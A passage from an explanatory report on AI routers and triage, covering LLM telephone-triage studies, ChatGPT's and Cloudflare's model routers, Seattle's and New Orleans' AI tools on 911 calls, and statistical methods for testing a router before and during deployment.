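The language model reads the note and answers the questions, but a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation. On 50 test cases, the system chose the right level of care 98% of the time. Without the guidelines, the same model, GPT-5.2, was right 42% of the time. Five expert nurses scored 94.4% on the same cases, but 50 cases are too few to show that the system's small lead over them is real. On the full set of 566 cases, the system scored 95% and the model alone 47%.

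Most of the improvement came from having the right guideline. When Janiszewski and colleagues pasted the selected guideline into the prompt and let the model decide for itself, it scored 90% on the full set. Answering each question separately added five points. This method also records which answer led to the recommendation, so a supervisor can check it.

The cases suit the system unusually well because the publisher of the guidelines wrote each one to test a single question in one guideline. On two sets of cases from other researchers, the system scored only 41% and 58%, and clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details the guidelines require. The system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, so if the note leaves out the caller's chest pain, the system answers "no" to every question about it. Janiszewski and colleagues are working on a version that can mark an answer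 as unknown and then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

Selecting one of 314 guidelines is also a routing problem. A guideline for the wrong complaint may not include a question about the dangerous symptom, so even correct answers to all its questions may not help the caller. The system can recover through the links between guidelines, but only if a question in the wrong guideline leads to the right guideline.

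### How often people get it wrong

Human dispatchers and nurses make triage errors too, and their error rates depend on how an error is defined. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian paper, cites a Swedish study in which dispatchers under-triaged 4.8% of patients, close to the rate at the Swiss dispatch center described earlier. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) found a median of 1.5% under-triage and 10.0% over-triage across 122,384 ambulance responses in Novara, Italy. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* found that Finnish dispatchers also overestimated urgency much more often than they underestimated it.

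Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Sax and colleagues (2023) of more than five million visits to US emergency departments. Staff assigned the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits, and under-triage made up 3.3% of all visits. The under-triage rate is low because most patients aren't in danger and can't be seriously under-triaged. Aljohani and colleagues cite the same study's finding that staff recognized only about 66% of high-acuity (very ill) patients, which means they missed about 34% of them.

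| Who judged | Cases | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 chatbots | Written psychiatric emergencies | 5.5% of emergencies |
| ChatGPT Health | Four written emergencies in 16 versions | 51.6% of emergencies |
| *ALLMTS* | 566 written telephone cases | 4% of all cases |
| GPT-5.6 | Simulated conversations from hospital records | 37% of all cases |
| Claude Fable 5 | Simulated conversations from hospital records | 41% of all cases |
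| US emergency department staff | More than five million real visits | 3.3% of all visits; about 34% of high-acuity patients |
| Swedish dispatchers | Real emergency calls | 4.8% of patients |

The table can't show whether AI or people are better at triage. The chatbots' 5.5% is much lower than the 34% for hospital staff, but the chatbots had a complete written account of each case, while the staff had a real patient and a few minutes. The 37% and 41% are much higher than the 3.3%, but Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which nearly half the patients were at level 1 or 2, so there were many more chances to rate somebody too low. The standards also differ. Researchers compare dispatchers' ratings with what the ambulance crew finds, while *ELICITED* compares models' ratings with the level the hospital recorded, which may be wrong.

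A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases with the same information. The *ALLMTS* test, on which the nurses scored 94.4%, comes closest, but it covers only 50 written notes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 real patients at a Greek hospital. The best model matched the physicians' ratings 61.7% of the time, but the study treated those ratings as correct, so it couldn't measure the physicians' errors. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

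### What written cases leave out

The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and contained everything a clinician would need. Real emergency calls can be much less complete. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* describes an Italian study of patients who died after dispatchers first coded their calls as non-urgent. Most of those callers were relatives who didn't report life-threatening symptoms. The calls were shorter than others, and the dispatchers had not collected the vital information. A test built from complete cases leaves out calls like these, which people already misjudge.

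Missing facts also make AI triage worse, although the size of the effect varies. When Aljohani and colleagues removed the vital signs from their cases, the trained model's disagreement with the nurses rose from 25.9% to 29.8%. OpenEvidence, another AI medical product, took the same test as ChatGPT Health. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of emergencies described by symptoms alone and none of those that came with measurements. Asking questions recovers only some of the missing facts. After ten questions in *ELICITED*, GPT-5.6 had obtained 66% of the facts the simulated patient could give, and Claude Fable 5 had obtained 64%.

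In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole call, with one AI agent as the caller and another as the dispatcher. The caller could be, for example, the patient, a relative, a bystander or somebody who spoke little English. After each turn, a classifier assigned the call to one of 32 complaints, or to "lack of information", and the dispatcher received the instructions for that complaint. Four physicians rated 100 of these calls and judged that the dispatcher contacted the right additional services, such as the police or fire department, in 94% of them.

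This is closer to routing than the other studies because the dispatcher had to decide whom to involve. But the 94% reflects physicians' opinions of transcripts, and the physicians differed significantly on this question. Another language model played the services, so the simulation couldn't show what would have happened after a wrong choice. Li and colleagues also examined "premature misclassification", in which the system settled on a complaint too early. On the emergency line, that could mean treating the call as a request for a form before the caller has mentioned her chest.

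Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't reproduce background noise or extreme distress. The caller agent wrote frightened sentences, but a dispatcher on a real line has to understand somebody who is sobbing, breathless or shouting over traffic. The simulation also leaves out accents. The dispatcher agent can easily read typed text from a caller who "speaks little English", but on a real call, speech recognition might turn an accented "chest" into another word before the router sees it. Recordings of real conversations would help. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from real emergency department triage, but only with patients who were not critically ill.

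## Routers in daily use: chatbots, developer tools and emergency calls

Chatbots, developer tools and emergency call centers use AI to help decide who or what handles a request. Their operators see how real people phrase requests and react, but publish little about how often the choice is wrong. Most of the public evidence comes from product announcements, news reports and a council hearing.

### ChatGPT's automatic model switching

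Hundreds of millions of people began using a router when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, the system consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the request needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this".

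OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals work only if the user notices a problem. A user who gets a fluent but wrong answer from the fast model has no reason to switch to the slower one, so neither signal will record the router's mistake.

The day after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the router had been out of action for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Users saw a single product name, so they had little way to tell that the fault was in the routing rather than the models. Altman promised to change how the router chose between the two models and to make it clearer which one was answering. Within a week, users could choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, and paying users could again choose GPT-4o,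 an older model that OpenAI had removed at launch.

Altman also reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. So the new system brought reasoning models to many people who had never picked one from a menu. The figures don't separate the router's choices from the users' own, or show whether the questions that reached the reasoning model were the ones that needed it.

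In September 2025, OpenAI's post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the router would also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI made the change because, it said, its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently. This is a form of escalation in which the safer default is another AI model.

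Some subscribers objected when they noticed a different model answering in chats where they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to single messages and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The objections are unsurprising even if the detector was good, because the messages it looks for are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 45 of the 50 sensitive ones and about 1,000 others, so about 96% of the switches would be false alarms.

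Those switches could still be justified, because a flagged message in this example has about a 4% chance of being sensitive, above the 2% threshold from the earlier emergency-line example. But that assumes that an unwanted switch does little harm and that the other model responds better. OpenAI changed its choice of model in early October, when it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle distress better and began sending sensitive parts of conversations there.

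In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default and had to select the reasoning model themselves. Wired, which reported the change, noted that reasoning models are slower and more expensive to run. Most of OpenAI's users were therefore back to one fixed model with a manual override, the baseline that many learned routers in the benchmarks barely beat. None of these announcements included an error rate for the router.

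### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Developers who build software on language models can buy routing as a service. In October 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released Auto Router as a public beta. It is part of AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to models from different providers. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence, and the router uses these scores to pick a model.

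The stakes score is unusual because none of the training objectives described earlier has a separate term for how much harm a mistake does. "Delete the old customer records from the live database" is a short, clear and technically simple request, so a router that scored only complexity and ambiguity would send it to a cheap model despite the harm a mistake could do.

In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from Anthropic, at a third of the cost. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a failure costs. If a task costs $c$ on Opus, the router saves $\tfrac{2}{3}c$ per task but adds 0.10 failures, so the two options break even when one failure costs

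$$L = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\,c}{0.10} \approx 6.7\,c$$

For a task that costs 30 cents on Opus, that comes to \$2, or two minutes of a programmer's time at \$60 an hour. Many failed coding tasks take longer than that to notice and repair. The router would be the better choice for sorting support emails, where a failure may cost a few cents.

This calculation uses the average cost of a failure, but the stakes score is supposed to make the router's failures cost less than average. If the score works, the ten lost points come mostly from tasks where a mistake hardly matters; otherwise, they include serious failures such as deleted databases. A success rate counts all failures equally, so Cloudflare would need to report failures by stakes to show that the score is useful.

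A comparison with one strong model also leaves out the random mix that beat or matched every commercial router in the test by Wang, White and colleagues. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as Opus, sending a random 26% of tasks to Opus and the rest to the cheap model costs about a third as much as using Opus for everything. The mix's success rate would be lower than Opus's by 74% of the gap between the two models, so Auto Router's ten-point drop would be an improvement only if that gap is wider than about 13.5 points.

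According to InfoQ, practitioners have also questioned how a router can keep track of the stakes during a long agent session. An agent may send dozens of requests in one job. A developer might mention in the first message that the database holds live customer data, then write "yes, go ahead" in the fortieth, which looks simple and harmless on its own. A high score for context dependence could indicate that the message's meaning depends on earlier ones, but the router would still need access to the first message or a record of how serious it was.

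One possible remedy is to keep the highest stakes score of the session and apply it to every later request. This would protect the database, but it would also send every trivial follow-up question to the expensive model, and the savings would shrink as the session got longer.

### Seattle's AI prompts on 911 calls

In Seattle, AI advises human dispatchers on whether to transfer some emergency callers to a service staffed by human nurses. Although this isn't routing among AI agents, it is similar in that an automated system judges which service suits a caller, one service costs less than the other, and somebody who needs help quickly could end up in the wrong place.

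The nurse line came first, in February 2022, when the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some 911 callers with minor problems to nurses at a Texas call center run by its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The department expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

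AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances don't arrive promptly. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that in 2022 the department changed the contract to exempt ambulances ordered by a nurse, rather than a dispatcher, from both the time standards and the city's tracking. Callers transferred to the nurse line therefore also lose a guarantee about how soon help will arrive.

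The AI comes from Corti, a Danish company. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation published in June, reports that Corti used Seattle calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest. In 2019, the department signed an agreement giving Corti access to 911 calls for training. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process on Corti's software. At first, it used the AI only to check completed calls, for instance to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

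Live prompts began in December 2023. The AI monitors every medical 911 call and shows the dispatcher a message when it detects one that seems suitable for the nurse line. The department says it uses the AI during live calls only for the nurse line.

As described, the AI can suggest the nurse line when a dispatcher is about to send an ambulance to somebody with a minor problem, but it gives no warning when a dispatcher is about to transfer somebody with a heart attack to the nurse line. The tool can therefore reduce over-triage but can't correct a dispatcher's under-triage, and it adds to under-triage each time a dispatcher accepts a wrong prompt.

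### What a 32% increase in transfers means

The main published result is an increase in the number of calls sent to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti press release, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

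More transfers are a success only if the additional callers didn't need an ambulance quickly, which the 32% increase alone doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 calls went to the nurse line before the prompts, and 1% of them were urgent. A 32% increase adds 320 calls. If 1% of these are also urgent, the nurse line gets about 3 more urgent callers. But dispatchers would not have transferred these additional calls unprompted, so they may well be closer to the borderline. If 5% of them are urgent, the nurse line gets 16 more urgent callers, and the total rises from 10 to 26.

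The cause of the increase is also uncertain. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, has said calls are rising rapidly, and more calls would probably bring more transfers even without prompts. Comparing the share of calls transferred with and without the tool over the same period would give a better indication of the tool's effect.

Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. According to a report on a 2025 symposium, he acknowledged that this didn't happen, but said the team had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The published figures are a weak basis for that step, because a mistake on a more serious call does more harm and nobody has reported how often the tool is wrong on minor ones.

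Dispatchers' transfer rates still differ, which fits the department's claim that people make the decisions. If everyone obeyed the prompts, the rates should have moved closer together. Beekman quotes Corti's reply that trained dispatchers make every determination under the department's own protocols and that Corti's role is "to support that work, not replace or override clinical judgment". The department says it doesn't penalize dispatchers who ignore a prompt.

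However, dispatchers would have the final say whether they accepted 95% of prompts or 20%, so their authority doesn't show how much the AI influences them. To measure that influence, the department would have to publish how many prompts appear, how often dispatchers accept them, and how often they would have transferred the call without the prompt.

### Disclosure and the 2019 warning about bias

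The department did not tell callers that an AI was monitoring their calls, and it introduced the prompts without a public review. It also had not assessed the tool under Seattle's surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of certain technologies that observe or analyze people. When the Seattle Times asked, officials could not explain how they measured the tool's success or itemize its cost beyond a current total of about $260,000 a year.

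The Seattle Fire Department and its vendor, Corti, had disclosed the tool publicly, but they had not told the people whose calls it was analyzing. The department's *2023 annual report* briefly mentions launching "an AI component" in the dispatch system to route calls more quickly. Corti had promoted its work in Seattle since at least 2021, when a press release on Business Wire announced that its software was helping the city's 911 dispatchers assess calls. Callers with a medical emergency also have no realistic way to opt out.

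Seattle handled another Corti product more openly. In August 2026, the city completed an assessment of a pilot in which ambulance crews use Corti to transcribe conversations with patients. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the software where possible, and patients can refuse it. A crew member checks the transcript and the extracted information before copying anything into the medical record. The 911 prompts lacked these safeguards, even though a wrong prompt could do more immediate harm.

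In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department in a memo that using AI on medical 911 calls would carry equity risks. The memo covered possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of Seattle Times reporting from November, concludes that those recommendations apparently led to almost no action.

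Scoggins told the city council that the tool can show a message based on the caller's words, pace and tone. All three vary with accent, disability and culture as well as with how ill somebody is. A caller who stays calm in a crisis, or whose speech the software transcribes badly, could look like a less urgent case. No published evidence shows that this has happened in Seattle. To find out, the department would need to identify which transfers were wrong and then compare them between groups of callers.

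### The September 2026 hearing

The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Scoggins stressed that the dispatcher decides whether to send a call to the nurse line. But he said that tracking the calls afterwards was up to AMR, because they had been identified as lower-level emergencies and were "now out of our system".

That classification itself needs checking. If a dispatcher wrongly classifies a call as minor, with or without a prompt from the AI, the mistake also removes the call from the city's tracking.

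The best-known case of harm on the nurse line involved Pamela Hogan, 71, who called 911 in 2022 and was transferred to the line. She then waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, even though she called 911 back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

The live AI prompts did not contribute to Hogan's transfer, because the department introduced them more than a year later. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gets this wrong. Its AI-generated summary links the tool to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. Anyone who uses that database to count harms could therefore attribute Hogan's case to AI. The case does show how badly a transfer can go. The contract allowed the long wait,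 and the same rules still applied when the prompts began to increase the number of transfers.

Bob Kettle, the committee's chair, pointed out that the city can't know whether Hogan's wait was unusual, since it doesn't track such waits. Kettle wants the city to track them and to consider time standards, which some other cities with nurse lines have. Scoggins said AMR would have to agree to any change, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025.

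Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington is evaluating the AI program, but they didn't immediately give details. In November, after the 2019 memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend the tool until a public evaluation is complete.

### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans lets an AI system speak to some emergency callers itself, but only under narrow conditions. When a car crashes on a busy road, many drivers may report it at once and fill the queue. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes how the city's 911 agency uses a tool from the company Carbyne to screen these calls:

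1. The tool can take a call only if all human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a crash that somebody has already reported.
2. It then works out whether the caller is reporting the same crash.
3. If so, it can give the caller information or updates. If not, it routes the call to a human.

This is closer to a router than Seattle's tool, because the system decides whether the caller needs a person. The first step is a fixed rule that limits the harm from a bad decision in the second. For example, a caller across town with chest pain can't reach the AI, so it can't misjudge that call. The agency says it has used the tool for about two years and has safeguards that let callers reach a person.

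The remaining risk lies within those 200 meters. A bystander might have a heart attack next to the wreck, and the tool would have to recognize that as a separate emergency. A harder case is a caller who reports the same crash with new information, such as that one of the cars is now on fire. Treating that call as a duplicate would miss what the caller needs, even though the event is the same.

Any error rate should also be compared with what would happen without the tool. The tool runs only when no call-taker is free, so callers would otherwise wait in a queue. If it wrongly dismisses one urgent caller but frees the line for three others, it could still reduce harm overall. To know whether it does, we would need data on both the dismissed callers and everyone else's waiting times.

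The public discussion, however, was about whether AI would replace dispatchers. The Shreveport Times wrote in its headline that AI would answer 911 calls "instead of a human", although it noted in the article that the tool would not replace dispatchers. The agency had to issue a clarification.

### AI on non-emergency lines

More call centers use AI on their non-emergency numbers, which people call about noise, parking and other matters that can wait. NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) attributes the appeal to staff shortages and the large number of non-emergency calls at many centers. The same people often answer both emergency and non-emergency calls. Max Keenan, co-founder of the startup Aurelian, says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* that waits on non-emergency lines can reach 40 minutes. Aurelian sells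 the AI that Snohomish County uses, so Keenan has an interest in describing the problem as large.

Neighboring Kitsap County has introduced AI on its non-emergency line too. In Massachusetts, Westcomm Regional Dispatch is phasing in a multilingual system, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Language support helps callers who would otherwise wait a long time for an interpreter, but the system has to recognize danger in every language it offers.

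On these lines, the caller makes the first routing decision by choosing which number to dial. Most people probably choose correctly, but some will underestimate their symptoms or not want to bother anyone. The caller with chest pain could easily ring the non-emergency number because she thinks she is calling about the form. The AI agent then has to notice the symptom and transfer her. Such calls are rare, so the agent could mishandle them and still have a high overall success rate.

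Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on the views of 740 emergency communications professionals in December 2026. Its headline figure is that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents preferred to start using AI for routine work, such as transcribing calls, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

The 42% combines centers that use AI every day with centers still considering it, and a transcription tool doesn't route anyone. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of centers where AI affects who gets an ambulance.

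### How missing follow-up hides routing errors

Wrong decisions to send help are better documented than wrong decisions not to send it. If a dispatcher sends an ambulance for a minor problem, the crew sees the patient and can record that the trip was unnecessary. If a dispatcher sends a caller to a nurse line and stops tracking the call, there may be no record of a mistake. The table shows what a fire department in Seattle's position would probably learn.

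| What happens | What the department would probably learn |
|---|---|
| An ambulance goes to a caller with a minor problem | The crew reports it |
| A transferred caller has a minor problem and recovers | Nothing |
| A nurse recognizes an emergency and orders an ambulance | Little, unless the contractor shares its records |
| A transferred caller gets worse and rings 911 again | There is a new call, which somebody has to connect to the first |
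| A transferred caller gets worse and travels to a hospital alone | Nothing, unless somebody links the hospital's records |
| A transferred caller dies at home | Perhaps a later call about a death, or a lawsuit |

There is no way to tell callers who recovered apart from callers who got to a hospital on their own. If the department counts both as successful transfers, it will overestimate how safe the transfers are.

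The size of this effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let $m$ be the true share of emergencies that end up on the nurse line, and $v$ the share of those mistakes that the department eventually finds out about. Suppose it correctly identifies all the other emergencies when the ambulance arrives. The miss rate that it sees in its own records is then

$$m_{\text{seen}} = \frac{v\,m}{(1-m) + v\,m}$$

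If 4% of emergencies go to the nurse line and the department learns of a quarter of those, it records a miss rate of about 1%. If the true rate then doubles to 8% but the department learns of only an eighth of the misses, it still records about 1%. A service can therefore get much worse without its statistics changing if it also tracks its misses less closely.

A router that learns from past calls can also be misled when nobody follows up on them. If the training data count every transfer without a complaint as correct, the router learns that transfers are nearly always safe and recommends more of them, which produces more transfers without complaints. Corti has used Seattle's calls to train its AI for the department, but the public accounts don't cover what counted as a correct decision, so it isn't clear whether that system has this problem. ChatGPT's router had a milder version of it,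 because a user who believed a wrong answer looked much like a satisfied one.

Case reports can partly fill the gap. Hogan's case showed how a 911 call led to a ten-hour wait without anyone breaking a rule under the ambulance contract, which contained an exemption that no benchmark in this field would have found. A single well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure is possible, and it can point to the missing safeguard.

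A case report can't provide a rate, though, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Hogan's case became public through a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation, which might not have happened if the caller had no family or lawyer. A case report alone also can't establish that an AI tool caused a transfer to the nurse line, since human dispatchers transferred callers there before the prompts existed.

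The published accounts also contain errors, some against the AI and some in its favor. The incident database linked the AI to a lawsuit over events that happened before the prompts, and the New Orleans headline suggested that a machine would replace human call-takers. But Corti's press release overstated the increase in transfers by more than half. Reporters and officials corrected some of these claims only because they could check the dates and counts.

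Seattle may already have some of the tools for proper follow-up. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026), a city bulletin, describes new software, built with the fire department and the University of Washington School of Medicine, that links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes. If the linked data included calls transferred to the nurse line, researchers could look for people who reached a hospital soon after a transfer. They would also need death records and the contractor's data to look for harm among people who never reached a hospital.

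## How to test a router before and during use

Seattle's fire department introduced AI prompts on 911 calls without tracking what happened to the callers its dispatchers transferred. The operator of the fictional emergency line can avoid this problem by deciding, before the router takes its first call, how to detect bad assignments. Public bodies have issued relevant advice since 2025, but most of it concerns models or agents rather than routers.

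In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. The draft describes its practices as preliminary. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and Singapore, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers models whose answers software can grade, and leaves tests of agents to other documents.

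The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing agents individually and together, over whole jobs. It also recommends repeating tests, because the same input can produce different behavior. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 after consulting more than 60 organizations, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, proposes four stages: simulation, a realistic but isolated environment, a small pilot, and full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes more people to possible harm, so it should start only once the earlier results are satisfactory.

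A test procedure for a router can combine this advice with the experiments in earlier sections. Some steps have much better support than others:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Compare the router with one fixed agent, a simple rule and the oracle choice | Benchmarks in which learned routers barely beat simpler choices, or lost to them |
| Report recall and harm beside selection accuracy | Experiments in which accuracy hid failures; the harm weights are a judgment |
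| Check calibration and escalation | Triage tests in which models were confident about missed emergencies |
| Test thousands of emergencies | Arithmetic |
| Change the agents, wording and callers | Experiments on wording; the tests for accents and missing agents are proposals |
| Run the router silently first | A proposal, though software for it exists |
| Follow outcomes and audit low-urgency calls | A proposal, prompted by cases such as Seattle's |
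| Assign some calls at random | Established statistics; its use on an emergency line is a proposal |
| Retest after changes | Official advice and expert judgment |

### Comparing the router with simpler choices

Testers can write simulated calls and run all three agents on each one. They should repeat each run several times and average the results, so that the oracle choice depends less on lucky successes. The table below shows made-up results for 1,000 calls: 50 emergencies, 600 form requests and 350 other questions. For simplicity, each call has one right agent. A missed emergency carries a penalty of 50 units, as in the earlier example, and any other wrong assignment carries a penalty of 1.

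| Way of choosing | Emergencies missed | Other wrong assignments | Selection accuracy | Harm-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the records agent | 50 | 350 | 60.0% | 2,850 |
| Always the emergency agent | 0 | 950 | 5.0% | 950 |
| Keyword rule | 10 | 150 | 84.0% | 650 |
| Router, picking the likeliest agent | 8 | 30 | 96.2% | 430 |
| Router, with a low threshold for emergencies | 1 | 220 | 77.9% | 270 |
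| Oracle choice | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With the low threshold, the router is wrong on more than a fifth of calls but causes the least harm of any option except the oracle. The best single agent also depends on the measure: the records agent is the most accurate, but the emergency agent causes less harm. If testers compared the router's first version only with the records agent, it would appear to reduce harm by 2,420 units, but compared with the emergency agent the reduction is only 520.

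Measuring recall for each type of task can reveal failures that don't show in an average. The keyword router that Chen and colleagues tested was right on 62% of all tasks but failed on every task with missing or misleading labels. MetaOrch also had high overall accuracy but failed on nearly all the generalist tasks.

Testers should also give cost the same weight as the operator will, because changing that weight can reverse the ranking of routers. Feng and colleagues scored their routers at five weightings of quality and cost. On ordinary text tasks, RouterDC came first when only quality counted and tenth of eleven when cost counted most. On images and video, MLPRouter was near the bottom when only quality counted but ranked first once cost made up at least 40% of the weight.

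Even a perfect score against the labels doesn't show that callers get help. LiteLLM, which makes software for passing requests to language models, warns in its documentation that a classifier can match a tester's labels even if the selected model answers badly. Testers of the emergency line should therefore check whether a simulated ambulance goes out. They can also deliberately misroute some test calls to the records agent and count how often it hands them back. The operator shouldn't assume that the agent will do so, because later steps rarely corrected hidden errors in the fault-injection experiments.

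### How many emergencies the test needs

One miss in 50 emergencies, as in the table, is weak evidence of safety. The true miss rate could still be as high as 9% (the 95% upper bound). The calculation is simplest when there are no misses at all. A router with a true miss rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent emergencies without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

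$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With no misses in 300 emergencies, the bound is about 1%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 4,700, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. Testers have to choose the test before they start, because adding calls until the result looks good passes unsafe routers too often.

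A router has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If it misses 1 emergency in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 emergencies without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A router that fails the test may still be within the limit, but the operator doesn't have good evidence that it is.

If 5% of calls are emergencies, collecting 3,000 emergencies takes about 60,000 calls, so most of the test cases will have to be simulated. If testers write 100 emergencies and have a language model reword each one 30 times, but the router treats all versions of an emergency alike, the test has only 100 independent cases and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. The test of ChatGPT Health had the same weakness, because it used four emergencies in 16 versions each. NIST recommends a statistical model called the generalized linear mixed model, which often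 measures the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current techniques. It can account for related cases, but it can't make up for having too few distinct emergencies.

Simulated callers also differ from real ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the simulation produces no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 simulated emergencies without a miss, that bound is about 0.1%, and a factor of 5 gives a planning figure of 0.5%. The operator has to choose the factor by judgment until they can compare the simulation with real calls.

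The grader can miss failures as well. A language model will probably grade most of the transcripts, since there will be thousands. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample. If the grader detects a share $s$ of the missed emergencies, a test of $n$ emergencies with no reported misses gives an upper bound of about $3/(sn)$ on the miss rate. With $s = 0.9$, it takes about 3,300 emergencies to support the 1-in-1,000 limit. To estimate $s$, testers have to include many known misses in the sample that humans check, since a typical sample might contain none.

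Reid and colleagues recommend stress tests for finding rare failures, because repeating normal conditions may never produce them. On the emergency line, testers could write calls in which the caller mentions the dangerous symptom last or plays it down. These calls show where the router fails, but testers shouldn't pool them with the 3,000, because they can't use deliberately difficult calls to estimate how often the router fails in ordinary emergencies.

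### Calibration and escalation

The 2% threshold from the cost calculation is useful only if the router's low probabilities are about right. To check them, testers group calls by the router's estimated probability of an emergency, then count the actual emergencies in each group. The test set must contain emergencies and other calls in roughly their natural proportions.

Among 1,000 calls that the router rates at 1%, there should be about 10 emergencies. If there are 50, the actual rate is about 5%, which is above the threshold, so all of those calls should have gone to the emergency agent. A group of 100 calls is too small to detect this reliably. With a true rate of 5%, it would contain two or fewer emergencies about 12% of the time, and a count that low could easily occur at a true rate of 1%.

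Small changes to a threshold can have large effects. In Bala's tests on the development data, the trained encoder's F1 score was 73.4 at a threshold of 0.5, 90.4 at 0.6, and 83.9 at 0.7. Testers should therefore set thresholds on one set of calls and measure the results on another. Otherwise they may pick a value that happens to suit the test.

A plot of errors against the share of calls escalated shows whether the router escalates the right ones. Suppose the router in the table above escalates its least confident calls first, and the staff recognize every emergency they receive. The router started with 8 missed emergencies, so the results might look like this:

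| Share of calls escalated | Misses left, escalating by confidence | Misses left, escalating at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 3 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 1 | 6.4 |

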